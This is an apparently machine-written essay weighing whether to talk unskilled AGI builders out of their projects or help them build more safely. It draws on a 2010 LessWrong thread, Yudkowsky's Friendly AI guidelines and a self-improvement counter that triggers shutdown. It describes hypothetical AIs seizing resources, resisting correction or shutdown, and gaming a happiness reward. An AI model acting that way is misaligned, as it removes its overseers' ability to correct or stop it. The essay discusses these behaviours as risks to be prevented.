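# Advising a well-meaning but unskilled AGI project: "don't build it" or "build it more safely"

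## What to tell someone who is going to build AGI

On 14 January 2010 Stuart Armstrong asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, what he should tell a friend who was about to start programming an AI. In his post, *Advice for AI makers*, he called "don't do it" vital advice that the friend was unlikely to follow, and asked whether there was a way to make the coding less dangerous. The friend had told Armstrong that he would make too little difference to the subject to create much risk.

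Since about 2001, people who fear advanced AI have repeatedly had to choose between trying to talk a builder out of it and assuming he will build it anyway and trying to make the result safer. Which does more good depends on the builder and on the technology, which has changed a great deal since Armstrong asked this question.

### How a well-meaning builder could cause a disaster

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most of the intellectual tasks a person can do. It could play chess, write software, run a business and learn an unfamiliar job. A chess program, by contrast, can only play chess and has no model of anything outside the game.

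Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they break into ten equally weighted abilities and score from 0 to 100 percent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition and most of its rivals, partly on the ground that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. The dispute has limited bearing on safety, because the worry is about systems that can plan across many domains, and a system could do that while scoring zero on hearing, one of the ten abilities.

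A well-meaning programmer can still cause an accident. He writes down a goal, or a reward that stands in for one, and the system looks for the actions that score best by that measure. But what he wrote may differ from what he meant. In a weak system, the difference shows up as a bug, and he fixes it. A system that can plan in the wider world has many more ways to get a high score, including ones he never thought of, and some of them may destroy things he cared about but forgot to mention.

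One commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that an AGI with the goal of playing better chess would have a use for more computing power, and could get it by taking over the world. The trouble is that the goal takes no account of people, even though it isn't hostile to them.

The programmer also cannot count on the machine to notice the error. In reinforcement learning, a method that trains a program by rewarding it, the reward comes from outside and the program optimises it. The interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe* points out that such a program has no representation of its objective, so it cannot question whether the objective is wrong. A more sophisticated system might represent its goal and still resist correction, because it would do badly at that goal if it were given a new one or switched off.

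In its simplest form, this argument assumes that the system is far more capable than anything an amateur could write in 2010 and that it pursues its goal relentlessly rather than roughly. If either assumption fails, a wrongly specified goal produces a disappointing program instead of a catastrophe.

### The case for stopping

Restraint is the position that the right advice, or the right rule, is not to build the system at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000, argued for it from his own history. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he described looking back in late 2002 at AI proposals he had written in 1997 and concluding that, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have been lethal.

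The younger Yudkowsky did not think he was being reckless. He had careful arguments for accepting some risk, but they looked good only because he did not know how small a share of possible designs is safe. Someone who does not know that cannot judge how dangerous his ignorance is. Yudkowsky compares this to stepping on ground that may hide a landmine. The many clever reasons for taking the step sound much less clever to a person who can see the mine. The only rule that would have protected his younger self was not to proceed until he positively knew the ground was safe. An unskilled builder cannot know this, so by Yudkowsky's reasoning he should stop.

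I find the argument hard to fault as an account of self-deception. Its weak spot is elsewhere.

A person can be very good at building AI and have no skill at judging whether it is safe. So a builder who misjudges the danger may still produce something dangerous, even though, as Armstrong's friend more or less said in his own defence, the builders most likely to misjudge it are often the least likely to do so.

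Yudkowsky noticed that AGI researchers feared being overtaken by rivals far more vividly than they feared making a fatal mistake, and he thought this distorted their reasoning. A project can be the best one available and still be unsafe. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments that solving the safety problem would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who waited for the solution was unlikely to be first. Another commenter answered that there is no point in building something harmful sooner. That seems right about the builder's own conduct, but the world may not be any safer if he stops and a faster competitor carries on.

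Later advocates of restraint have tried to close that gap by proposing limits that would apply to everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for global enforcement, because anyone, anywhere, who built an AI far beyond human ability would threaten everybody. The blogger natezsharpe, in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, denies that AGI is inevitable and points out that societies have sometimes declined to deploy dangerous technologies. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists objections to restraint, including that all the effort might only delay the disaster by a few years.

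### Helping the person who will not stop

Harm reduction is the position that one should help make an AGI project less dangerous if it will go ahead anyway. If Armstrong's friend reads "don't" and ignores it, the warning has not made his program any safer, whereas a suggestion to keep the program off the internet might have.

The term "harm reduction" comes from drug policy, but the practice is older. *Accelerating harm reduction interventions to confront the HIV epidemic* traces it to 1926, when the British physician Humphrey Rolleston proposed treating opium addiction with morphine or heroin. In 1984 Amsterdam's health authorities, facing an outbreak of hepatitis B and pressure from a drug users' association, set up one of the first needle exchanges, where people who inject drugs can get clean syringes. HIV then made such measures urgent in many countries. According to *harm reduction the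 advocacy of science and the science of advocacy* (2014), Russell Newcombe was the first to use the term in print. He did so in 1987 in the British magazine *Druglink*. His starting point, as summarized in DrugWise's *Tag Archive for Druglink*, was that the "just say no" campaign had come too late or failed for many young people.

The International Harm Reduction Association's *What is Harm Reduction?* (2010) describes the aim as reducing the harms of drug use among people "unable or unwilling to stop". It says this should complement efforts to prevent drug use, not replace them. *Harm Reduction as an Alcohol-Prevention Strategy* (Single, 1996) adds that accepting that people drink implies neither approval nor disapproval. Armstrong similarly wanted to keep telling people not to build AGI, while also having something useful to tell those who will build it anyway.

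*Lessons learned from the Amsterdam Cohort Studies among people who use drugs* recounts that when two Dutch scientists presented needle exchange at an American conference in 1986, some in the audience worried that free needles would tempt other drug users to start injecting, and that this could outweigh the protection against HIV. At the time nobody had evidence either way. Ten years later, Single reported evaluations in which such programmes appeared to slow the spread of disease without raising drug use in the general population. *Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission*, an overview of 33 systematic reviews, associates needle exchange with a 10 to 40 percent lower risk of new HIV and hepatitis C infections, and rates the evidence as moderate. The Amsterdam researchers are cautious about what caused the decline there, because changes in drug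 markets, migration and deaths among users also contributed.

*AI Security is Harm Reduction* applies the idea of harm reduction to AI. Its example is a group of activists in Philadelphia who handed out clean needles in the early 1990s, when needles were illegal as drug paraphernalia. After many arrests, they won a legal exemption. Their supporters argued that if the harm was going to happen anyway, there may as well be less of it.

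The comparison with clean needles makes harm reduction for AGI look more promising than it is, though. Anyone can use a clean needle, but a safety measure for an AGI may take more skill to apply than the builder has. Health workers can also count infections and drop whatever fails to reduce them. Nobody can do that with AGI disasters, and the first one might leave no chance to try again. Drug users bear much of the risk themselves, whereas an AGI project puts other people at risk without their consent. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe by a fifth would still be an excellent result, but nobody would have a way of knowing that the measure had achieved it.

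### Four questions

The disagreement between the two positions comes down to four questions, and most of them have different answers for different builders.

- Can anyone dissuade the builder? Call the fraction by which advice lowers the chance that he goes ahead the dissuasion effect, *d*.
- Could he succeed? If he has no realistic chance of producing a dangerous system, neither kind of advice prevents much.
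- Do safety measures work in unskilled hands? Call the fraction by which they lower the chance of disaster, if he does build a dangerous system, the mitigation effect, *m*.
- Would someone else build it anyway? Call the chance that another person builds much the same thing if he stops the replacement chance, *r*.

Suppose that any replacement would be just as dangerous as the original builder. Advising him to stop then removes a fraction *d* × (1 − *r*) of the risk, where *d* is the chance that the advice dissuades him and *r* is the chance that someone replaces him if he stops. Helping him build more safely removes a fraction *m*. As an invented example, if *d* is 10 percent and *r* is 50 percent, the advice removes 5 percent of the risk, and safety help with an *m* of 10 percent removes twice as much. If the builder is easier to persuade (*d* = 40 percent) and a replacement is unlikely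 (*r* = 10 percent), the advice removes 36 percent of the risk, compared with 10 percent for the safety help.

The builder's chance of success doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies the risk on both sides, unless the help makes him a better programmer. If advice raises his chance of building a dangerous system by 20 percent and lowers the chance of disaster from such a system by 10 percent, the total risk is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. It rises by 8 percent even though he is more careful. The same objection was made to needle exchange in 1986. Evaluations of needle exchange were reassuring, but there are none for this kind of advice.

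### The builder of 2010 and the builder of 2026

An independent builder is a person or small group developing AI outside a large laboratory, with little or no safety staff. In 2010 such a builder had to write his AI from scratch, with no working general system to copy. Money and staff did not guarantee success. Commenters on Armstrong's post discussed Webmind, a start-up that tried to build an AGI during the dot-com boom, employed up to 130 people, and ran out of money before finishing. A lone programmer's chances were poor, and the difficulty of the problem protected the public more than any advice he was likely to get.

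By 2026 the builder can start with a system that already works, by adapting an open-weight model or setting up an agent, so he does not have to invent the intelligence himself. An open-weight model is a trained model whose parameters, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and alter. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, memory and accounts, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. The builder writes instructions in ordinary language and decides which files, accounts and machines the system can access.

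This changes the answers to the four questions. Whether he could succeed now depends largely on how capable a model other people have released, rather than on whether he could create a general system from nothing. If he stops, someone else is more likely to take his place, since thousands of others can download the same files. The safety measures are more ordinary, such as withholding a password, which takes less skill than specifying a goal that stays good for people in every circumstance. He is also more likely to cause an accident by giving a capable system careless instructions and too much access than by creating a new kind of mind with a badly written goal.

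Releasing the model's weights could also make it harder to regulate later. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, describes a regime that would gather all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres. People could still run existing models, which the paper treats as not catastrophically dangerous. If a catastrophically dangerous model appeared, the monitoring would have to extend to small clusters capable of running it. If that model's weights were open, copies might already be on private machines.

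The following cases run from guidelines for AGI projects in 2001 to home-built agents and draft treaties in 2026. Each involves a decision about whether or how to build, some advice or rule that bore on it, and enough of a public record to follow what happened. Not every builder is independent; OpenAI is included because its founders faced the replacement question so directly. Successful dissuasion is much harder to find than failure, because a person who reads a warning and quietly decides not to build leaves no code or announcement.

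## The Singularity Institute's guidelines for AGI projects, 2001 to 2003

In 2001 the Singularity Institute wanted to build AGI itself. Its stated goal was to create a seed AI, an AI that rewrites itself into more capable versions until it surpasses human intelligence. It also hoped to persuade rival projects to adopt its safety measures, so it had to decide what to ask of them.

The job fell to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who planned a short companion to a longer paper on AI design. *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced the draft in April 2001, after eight months of work, when it was twice as long as the rest of the paper it belonged to. The finished text, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), was published on 15 June as background to a much shorter set of recommendations, the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI that goes on helping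 people and not harming them however capable it becomes.

### What a project should install, and when

Yudkowsky set a lower standard for companies than for nonprofits, because companies have products to sell. He thought a nonprofit like the institute could install safeguards two or more stages before the AI needed them. He asked any company that seriously thought its AI might one day surpass people to install each structural safeguard one stage before it was needed. For the moral content, meaning what the AI knows about treating people well, he wanted the company to do the tenth of the work that yields nine-tenths of the benefit.

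He thought no commercial system of 2001 was likely to threaten humanity, but he worried that programmers would build something they could not make safe later. He advised them to write an AI's goals as explicit statements that the AI could examine, rather than embed them in procedures. Turning explicit goals into procedures is fairly easy, but the reverse is much harder.

The structural safeguards all concern how an AI treats its own goals. Each becomes necessary when the AI gains a particular ability:

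- Once the AI can resist changes to its goals, it needs to treat them as provisional. What the programmers tell it is then evidence about the right goals, and they may correct it. Yudkowsky called this "external reference semantics".
- Once its decisions depend on why the programmers judge as they do, it needs to know the principles behind their judgements, so that it can spot their mistakes ("shaper/anchor semantics").
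- Once it can understand its own design, it needs to model where that design came from and to recognise that the whole goal system could be faulty, not just one goal in it ("causal validity semantics").

Yudkowsky suggested starting the AI's teaching with typing errors. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly", corrects it, and explains that her finger slipped. The AI can then learn that what she typed can differ from what she meant, and that it should care about what she meant. Later it would learn to catch errors in her thinking. He wanted all three safeguards working by the time the AI had any real general intelligence.

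He believed a programmer could add the first safeguard to any existing AI that stored its goals explicitly. The other two are research problems, and an unskilled builder would have had little idea where to begin. The institute hoped to help by hiring a "Friendship Evangelist" to advise other projects. Because the evangelist would not work on the institute's own AI, they could sign those projects' confidentiality agreements. This was a practical form of harm reduction, but in 2001 the institute had no money for the position and no one to fill it.

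### "In case of Singularity, break glass"

Yudkowsky also wanted emergency provisions for a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves itself so fast that it surpasses human intelligence before anyone can react. He put them under the heading "In Case of Singularity, Break Glass", where "Singularity" means the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.

His example of a project without such provisions was Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for improving its own rules of thumb. When Lenat first ran it, there was no safeguard against a hard takeoff, which was avoided only because it turned out to be impossible. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered the risk. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, by contrast, calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, although they allegedly put the chance at three in a million.

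An AI may become able to take off before its programmers have taught it enough about treating people well. Its ability to take off depends on computing power and on how good it is at rewriting its code, neither of which is linked to its moral education. Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent", in which the AI slows down while the programmers catch up.

The simplest version is a counter. Suppose an AI normally makes about 1,000 improvements to itself a day. The counter goes up by one with each improvement, and the programmers reset it to zero whenever they check the system and find nothing wrong.

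- At 10,000 unchecked improvements, the programmers get an early alert.
- At 50,000, or fifty normal days' worth, self-improvement stops and the system calls the programmers in.
- At 51,000, the system saves its state and shuts down.

If everyone went on holiday for two weeks, an AI improving at its normal rate would make 14,000 improvements, and they would return to an alert. If the AI suddenly sped up, the system would stop long before they returned. Yudkowsky insisted on checking the count at every improvement because a fast AI could improve a great deal in an hour.

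He acknowledged the weaknesses. The counter doesn't measure the size of an improvement, so an AI could take off by making a few enormous ones. A primitive AI might mistake the counter for a bug and delete it. A more advanced one would notice that something had switched off its self-improvement, and would cooperate only if it accepted the reason. Even after a successful shutdown, the programmers would have to work out, without the AI's help, how to wake it safely.

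The pause also had to be short, or a careless project might overtake the careful one. If the public was likely to panic, Yudkowsky wanted a project in the middle of a takeoff to call the institute's evangelist and tell nobody else, not even him. That would have left an extraordinary decision to a few programmers and one adviser.

Still, an ordinary programmer could build the counter. Yudkowsky called this a mundane problem and recommended the counter for every self-improving system, whether or not its makers were aiming at AGI. The thresholds were only illustrations, since no AI capable of a takeoff existed to test them on.

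### Why the institute opposed bans and regulation

In the policy chapter, Yudkowsky put a minus sign beside "relinquishment", which means giving up the technology altogether. The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued for it in *Wired* in 2000, writing that "we" must give up certain technologies. Yudkowsky answered that no such "we" exists. Some countries might ban AI, but computers would keep getting faster, putting AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and finally of a lone hacker in a basement. SIAI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* likewise argued that the benefits of AI would make a restrictive global treaty very difficult to enforce.

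In terms of the four questions, Yudkowsky thought the replacement chance *r* was close to 1, and he expected the replacement to be worse because a ban would leave the field to people who cared less about safety. Suppose the replacement is *k* times as dangerous as the original builder. Advising the original builder to stop then removes a fraction *d* × (1 − *kr*) of the risk. If *r* is 80 percent and *k* is 1.5, *kr* is 1.2, so the result is negative. With a dissuasion effect *d* of 10 percent, the advice would raise the risk by 2 percent.

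This counts against restraint only when the builder who listens is more careful than his replacement. Armstrong's friend was well-meaning but unskilled, so his replacement might easily have been better. In that case *k* is below 1, and talking him out of the project helps even if someone else is certain to step in.

Yudkowsky also gave regulation a minus sign. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle the problem well. He thought a review board would help only when a leading project was less competent than the board, and would hinder all the others.

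He also doubted that anyone could write a suitable law. An inspector can check some design rules fairly easily, such as the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology guideline telling designers of self-replicating devices to encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it. But a law requiring Friendly AI would be more like one requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code divided into sensible, self-contained parts. A programmer who doesn't understand the idea will write code that only looks modular.

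The strategy marked with a plus sign was "selective support", which means picking the technology one wants to arrive first and speeding it up. It appeals to a small organisation because each extra supporter of a Friendly AI project helps a little, whereas a ban does nothing until its supporters have enough power to impose it. The strategy also implied that people should support the institute.

### Hibbard's objection

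Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought the institute had overlooked who would own the machines. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), dated 9 May, he argued that individual researchers might have the crucial ideas, but rich organisations would end up with them. He expected the dangerous AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion, not $5,000. Companies would build them for profit, and governments for political and military power.

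Hibbard saw no reason for such organisations to follow voluntary guidelines. Even if they did, each could define terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" to suit itself, because the institute had not defined them rigorously. He wanted a law, and an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the law.

Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied the next day that the greater danger was an accident. He argued that a company that tried to build an AI devoted to its profits would not get one, because making an AI want any particular thing is the hard part. He feared that people might use very large computers to produce an AI by brute force without understanding it.

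He conceded that his theory was incomplete. He said the guidelines were not a way to make programmers do anything against their will, and he saw little hope even for people who were "vaguely interested and casually agreeable". He could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher understood enough to have written them from scratch.

The argument went on for weeks. On 26 May, Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, set out three options: prohibit AI, leave it alone or regulate it. He agreed with Yudkowsky that prohibition was impossible, so neither man was defending restraint. Hibbard argued that outlaw projects would at least have to hide their computers and staff, which would slow them down. He answered the objection that officials would not understand the designs by saying that designers would have to prove their systems safe, as makers of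 other dangerous technologies do.

Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the odds. Hibbard admitted that his case rested on the danger of having no regulation, not on any confidence that he knew how to regulate. He suggested rewarding AIs for human happiness, which they would recognise from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected, as Hibbard's message of 30 May records, that an AI could satisfy this rule with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. The system would seem to work until it was powerful enough to replace people with the mannequins.

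That is a serious problem for a law as well as for a design, since an inspector would have approved the system while it was still weak. But Yudkowsky offered no equivalent safeguard against a reckless company. He said that Congress could not understand how little it knew. That may be true, but it still leaves the company free to carry on. Three years later Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked whether the institute meant to build AI first and take over before governments could react, and if not, how anyone would enforce its design except through government.

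The institute fixed part of the problem. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) acknowledged that the institute's newer theory no longer relied on the undefined terms, but complained that it still neglected politics.

### Can rules replace understanding?

If Yudkowsky's claim is right, guidelines cannot make a novice's project safe, even though novices need them most. Experts could have written the guidelines themselves. The institute's plan to send an evangelist to other projects would then work only if the evangelist could turn the programmers into experts. Otherwise, the honest advice to an unskilled builder would be to stop.

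But Yudkowsky was talking about making a project *safe*. Harm reduction only needs to make it safer, which his counter was meant to do. He thought that the counter, combined with a basic Friendliness goal that the programmers could correct, would give a project a "nonzero chance" of getting through a takeoff. He recommended the counter even to a project that did nothing else.

The value of a partial safeguard depends largely on the speed of progress. If an AI can go from harmless to unstoppable in a day, and an almost correct design kills everyone as surely as a bad one, partial safeguards achieve very little. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, enough time for people to see some failures coming and correct them. Ben Goertzel, another AGI researcher, thought this disagreement about speed was the key to the exchange. He later rejected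 both extremes, and *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) looks for ways to improve the odds without a guarantee.

Yudkowsky's claim does not apply to some rules. Anyone can obey "do not run it" without knowing how minds work. In the same message to Hibbard, Yudkowsky gave another fairly simple rule, that a young Friendly AI should not be meddling in the real world at all. These rules prohibit specific actions, and the builder can usually check whether he has complied, but he has no comparable way to check whether he has given an AI good goals.

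Simple prohibitions don't produce a Friendly AI, which is what the institute wanted, and they work only if the builder knows when they apply. Lenat could have promised never to run a dangerous self-improving program and still switched on Eurisko, because it did not strike him as dangerous.

Hibbard's proposal to put the burden of proof on designers partly avoids this problem, because the builder doesn't have to judge the danger himself. He only has to wait until he has convinced a regulator. Somebody still has to recognise a bad argument, however. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that a good safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy, is becoming a poor guide to whether its writers understand the system. An AI-generated one can read coherently even when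 nobody does. Barrett and colleagues propose testing whether the decision-maker can explain, challenge and revise the argument, and have devised such tests but not yet tried them.

Strict enough rules can also amount to restraint. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes precautions for a government-led project, some of which depend on scientific breakthroughs that have not happened. Following the rules would in effect delay AGI until they do, and the project's leaders should accept that.

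### The builder who stopped himself

Yudkowsky's own history suggests that his claim was, if anything, too generous. He understood enough in 2001 to write the institute's guidelines, but in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he recalled that he did not tell himself to stop, even after noticing the problem of Friendly AI. He acknowledged that he might fail without feeling that it could really happen, like a teenager who knows about car accidents but doesn't wear a seat belt.

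He changed course only in late 2002, a few months before he argued with Hibbard. This also weakens his earlier case against regulation, which relied on the brightest researchers to handle the danger, because he was presumably the sort of researcher he had in mind and he had been ready to go ahead.

He stayed in the field but gave up the plan to start coding and went back to working out what he did not know. He described the obstacle to stopping as partly social. An AGI researcher who says he is ready to write code and needs only funding gets some credit, while one who says "I'm not ready" loses standing at once. Other researchers did not recognise trying to understand the problem as a project in its own right. Advice to stop might therefore be easier to accept if it came with other respectable work to do.

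Yudkowsky says he stopped because a new understanding of optimisation, the process by which a system searches for whatever best achieves its goal, let him see what his old designs would have done. No outside rule or warning stopped him. He had tried to pass on such insights to other would-be AGI builders, and he recalls one partial success, with a man who had believed that an evolutionary algorithm, which breeds programs by keeping the best performers, needed only the right measure of fitness. Yudkowsky more or less convinced him otherwise.

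Yudkowsky's decision may not have averted much danger. One commenter ridiculed the idea that only self-restraint kept him from writing code that would destroy the world. The commenter has a point if Yudkowsky's designs would never have worked. Yudkowsky refused to say that he had nearly destroyed the world, because he thought the claim would flatter his ego. He also refused to use having no code to run as an excuse, because he had fully intended to write it.

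### Adding safety later

Yudkowsky's 2017 "Security Mindset" dialogues feature a company founder who would rather not stop building and hopes to add safety later. In 2001 Yudkowsky had recommended the opposite order, with even commercial projects installing each structural safeguard one stage early. If the early design leaves no room for safeguards, the founder may have to choose between rebuilding the product and selling it without them.

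The best reply on behalf of such a founder is that checklists help non-experts in other fields. A pilot can follow a pre-flight checklist without being able to design an aircraft, because someone with a deeper understanding has put the part the pilot needs into the list.

For a checklist to work, an expert must know what to put on it, and the user must be able to tell when each item is done. Aircraft designers can learn from crashes, but in 2003 there were no AGI accidents to study. Yudkowsky said he could not write a set of rules simple enough for a non-expert to follow safely. He left open whether such a set was possible.

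Rules for AI agents look more like an ordinary checklist. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes three principles: an agent should have only the access its task requires, people should be able to trace its identity, and they should be able to audit what it has done. A hobbyist doesn't need a theory of intelligence to check whether his agent keeps a log or can access his bank account. He could follow all three principles and still give the agent the wrong goal, but the agent would be able to do less damage and he would have a better chance of discovering the mistake.

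## The 2010 request for advice: dissuade the builder or help him?

Stuart Armstrong's friend had asked how to design a safer AI, not whether to build one, and Armstrong had already sent him links from LessWrong and the Singularity Institute. In *Advice for AI makers*, Armstrong said he hoped the replies would also become the basis for a "warning pack" for other AI makers, so the commenters were advising an unknown number of strangers as well as the friend, who might listen.

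Some commenters responded with technical precautions. Others thought it was a mistake to offer any.

### The builder who expects to fail

Armstrong's friend made the excuse that he would matter too little to create much risk. Armstrong half agreed, writing that the details of the approach didn't matter because his friend was unlikely to have a major success.

Yudkowsky answered that making an AI Friendly was a "humongous damn multi-genius-decade sized problem". He wrote that anyone serious about it had to accept that and then recruit other geniuses for ten or twenty years of work. He added that building AGI was also very hard, though less so, and that this difficulty was why the hordes of dabblers had not already killed everyone.

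That last remark somewhat helps the friend's case, because if the problem is too hard for dabblers and he is a dabbler, he is harmless. But Yudkowsky also thought AGI was easier than Friendly AI. As knowledge accumulates, a dabbler may eventually be able to build AGI but not Friendly AI.

People can also easily underrate a small chance of a very large disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that the friend has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. The world had about 6.9 billion people in 2010, so the expected toll is 690,000 deaths. The expected toll would be less than one death only if his chance were below about 1 in 7 billion.

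Other people had the same excuse. If 1,000 builders each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, each can truthfully say that he will almost certainly make no difference. But the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5 percent. With 10,000 builders, it is about 63 percent.

The builders' chances may not be independent, though. Much of the doubt about whether an amateur can build AGI comes from not knowing how hard the problem is, and the problem is equally hard for all of them. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that AGI is easy enough for each builder to have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster, and a 99 percent chance that none of them can succeed. Each builder's risk is still 1 in 10,000. But the thousand of them together have only about a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, because a disaster is almost certain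 if AGI is that easy and impossible otherwise.

This lowers the total risk but makes advice much less useful. If AGI is easy, talking the friend out of it achieves almost nothing, because the other 999 builders are more than enough to cause a disaster. Even if a warning stopped nine builders in ten, there would still be a 63 percent chance that at least one of the remaining hundred would cause a disaster. Safety measures do no better, since they would have to cut every builder's risk by nine-tenths to have the same effect.

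The friend's excuse also undermines his reasons for building an AGI, because a tiny chance of success shrinks the expected benefits as much as the expected harm. He would still enjoy programming and might learn from it, but he could get both from a less ambitious program. One commenter advised anyone who only wanted a useful tool to study statistics and machine learning first.

His chance of success would not stay the same either. Another commenter pointed out that a program might hit on self-improvement even if its maker never intended it. Someone replied that a chess program can consider only chess moves. But as AGI techniques improve, people who build specialised programs are likely to borrow them, perhaps with less thought about the danger. A naive developer becomes more dangerous as other people publish better research, even if his own skill doesn't improve.

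### Does survival show that dabblers are harmless?

Nobody had destroyed the world with an AI by 2010, which seems to support the friend. Some commenters doubted that this was evidence at all, because anyone alive to consider the question will find that the world has survived so far, however dangerous the past was.

The commenter cousin_it replied that this kind of selection works only on the past. If luck had saved humanity many times, people should expect to die soon, and each further year without a catastrophe should make that explanation less believable. Someone else disagreed, arguing that anyone around to check will find that the world has survived, whether or not it was lucky. A third commenter said that a person who plays Russian roulette and hears a click has excellent evidence that the chamber was empty.

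The friend's case does not depend on who was right, because survivors can observe how far earlier projects got as well as their own survival. If amateurs had often come close to a dangerous AI, there should be some record of near misses, such as programs that improved themselves alarmingly and then stalled. Researchers' actual results were much more modest. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a LessWrong discussion, a commenter cited a 2005 paper by leading researchers whose test was a simulated monkey in a five-by-five playroom with a light switch and a bell. He did not expect the simulated agent to escape and take over the world.

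Another commenter replied that visible progress may be a poor warning. Great ape and human brains are very similar, yet humans are vastly more effective, so the right combination of existing methods might likewise produce a sudden jump. This possibility is a reason not to put the friend's chance of success at zero, but the record still suggests that it was very low in 2010.

### "Don't design your own cipher"

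Paul Crowley, another commenter on Armstrong's post, compared the case to the familiar advice in cryptography not to design your own cipher. A cipher scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can recover it. An amateur's cipher looks secure to him because he cannot break it, but he may just lack the skill. A few tips will not fix this, and they may make him more confident.

Crowley concluded that making the friend even slightly less likely to go ahead would probably do more good than any other advice. He also thought that giving other advice would weaken the warning.

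The argument works only if safety tips weaken the warning. If they had no effect on it, Armstrong could give his friend both and lose nothing. But the friend could easily hear "don't do this, and if you do, keep it off the internet" as "do this carefully". He was likely to remember the tips because he had asked for them.

JamesAndrix objected that everyone exempts himself from maxims like this. A programmer can agree that people shouldn't design their own ciphers and still think his own is good. A general warning may therefore stop mainly the modest builders, who were perhaps the most likely to take precautions, while the confident ones continue.

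The warning can still do some good if it changes only a few minds. But a programmer who heeds the maxim about ciphers can use a published cipher that experts have spent years trying to break, and his product will work just as well. In 2010 nobody could offer the friend a tested AGI design to use instead, so to heed Crowley's version he would have had to give up the project.

One commenter also asked how anybody could persuade a builder to stop when the institute's own research director was helping to build an AGI.

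### How much the help has to achieve

Crowley did not put his argument into a formula. The following reconstruction is not his, but it shows what his conclusion depends on:

risk = chance that the builder goes ahead × chance that he then produces a dangerous system × chance of disaster given such a system

As before, *d* is the dissuasion effect of a warning and *m* is the mitigation effect of safety help. Let *d′* be the dissuasion effect of the same warning when help comes with it. If Crowley is right about dilution, *d′* is smaller than *d*.

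The warning alone leaves a fraction 1 − *d* of the original risk. The warning plus help leaves (1 − *d′*)(1 − *m*). Adding help is therefore better when

*m* > (*d* − *d′*) / (1 − *d′*)

Suppose a plain warning would cut the chance of the friend going ahead by 10 percent, while a warning with help would cut it by only 6 percent. For the help to be worth adding, it has to lower the chance of disaster, if he does go ahead, by more than 0.04/0.94, or about 4.3 percent, which is not a very demanding standard.

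The safety measures must achieve more if the help also makes him a better programmer. If he becomes 5 percent more likely to produce a dangerous system, *m* has to exceed 1 − 0.90/(0.94 × 1.05), or about 8.8 percent, roughly double the threshold without that gain in skill.

Crowley's position is strongest when the builder is open to persuasion. If a plain warning would cut his chance of going ahead by 40 percent, and a warning diluted with safety advice would cut it by only 20 percent, the advice has to lower the chance of disaster if he does go ahead by more than 25 percent to make up the difference. An unskilled builder probably couldn't achieve that with a list of tips.

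Armstrong thought his friend was the opposite sort of person, and wrote in the comments that his friend was "going to do it anyway". Adding help can't weaken a warning much if the builder is going to ignore it. If the warning would have had an effect of only 2 percent, and adding help would have ruined it completely, help is still worth giving if *m* is above 2 percent.

For such a builder, Crowley has to rely on the claim that safety tips achieve almost nothing. Yudkowsky held a similar view of guidelines for non-experts in 2003, but reducing the risk by 2 percent is a far lower standard than making the project safe.

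The chance of replacement, *r*, lowers the standard further, because stopping the friend then does less good and weakening the warning does less harm. When the replacement is equally dangerous and gets no help, the first break-even figure is simply multiplied by 1 − *r*. With *d* at 10 percent and *d′* at 6 percent, the help must achieve the following:

| Chance of replacement | Break-even *m* if his skill is unchanged | Break-even *m* if a dangerous system becomes 5% likelier |
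|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 5.2% |

The right-hand column falls much more slowly. Even if a replacement were certain, the help would have to lower the chance of disaster by 4.8 percent just to offset the friend's extra skill. So when replacement is likely, an adviser should worry less about seeming to approve of the project and more about what he is teaching. Telling the friend to keep the system away from the network teaches him almost nothing about building minds, but spending an hour explaining why his learning algorithm doesn't work could make him considerably more dangerous.

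The table would look worse for help if, as is quite likely, the replacement were more careful than the friend.

### The plan to rebuild EURISKO

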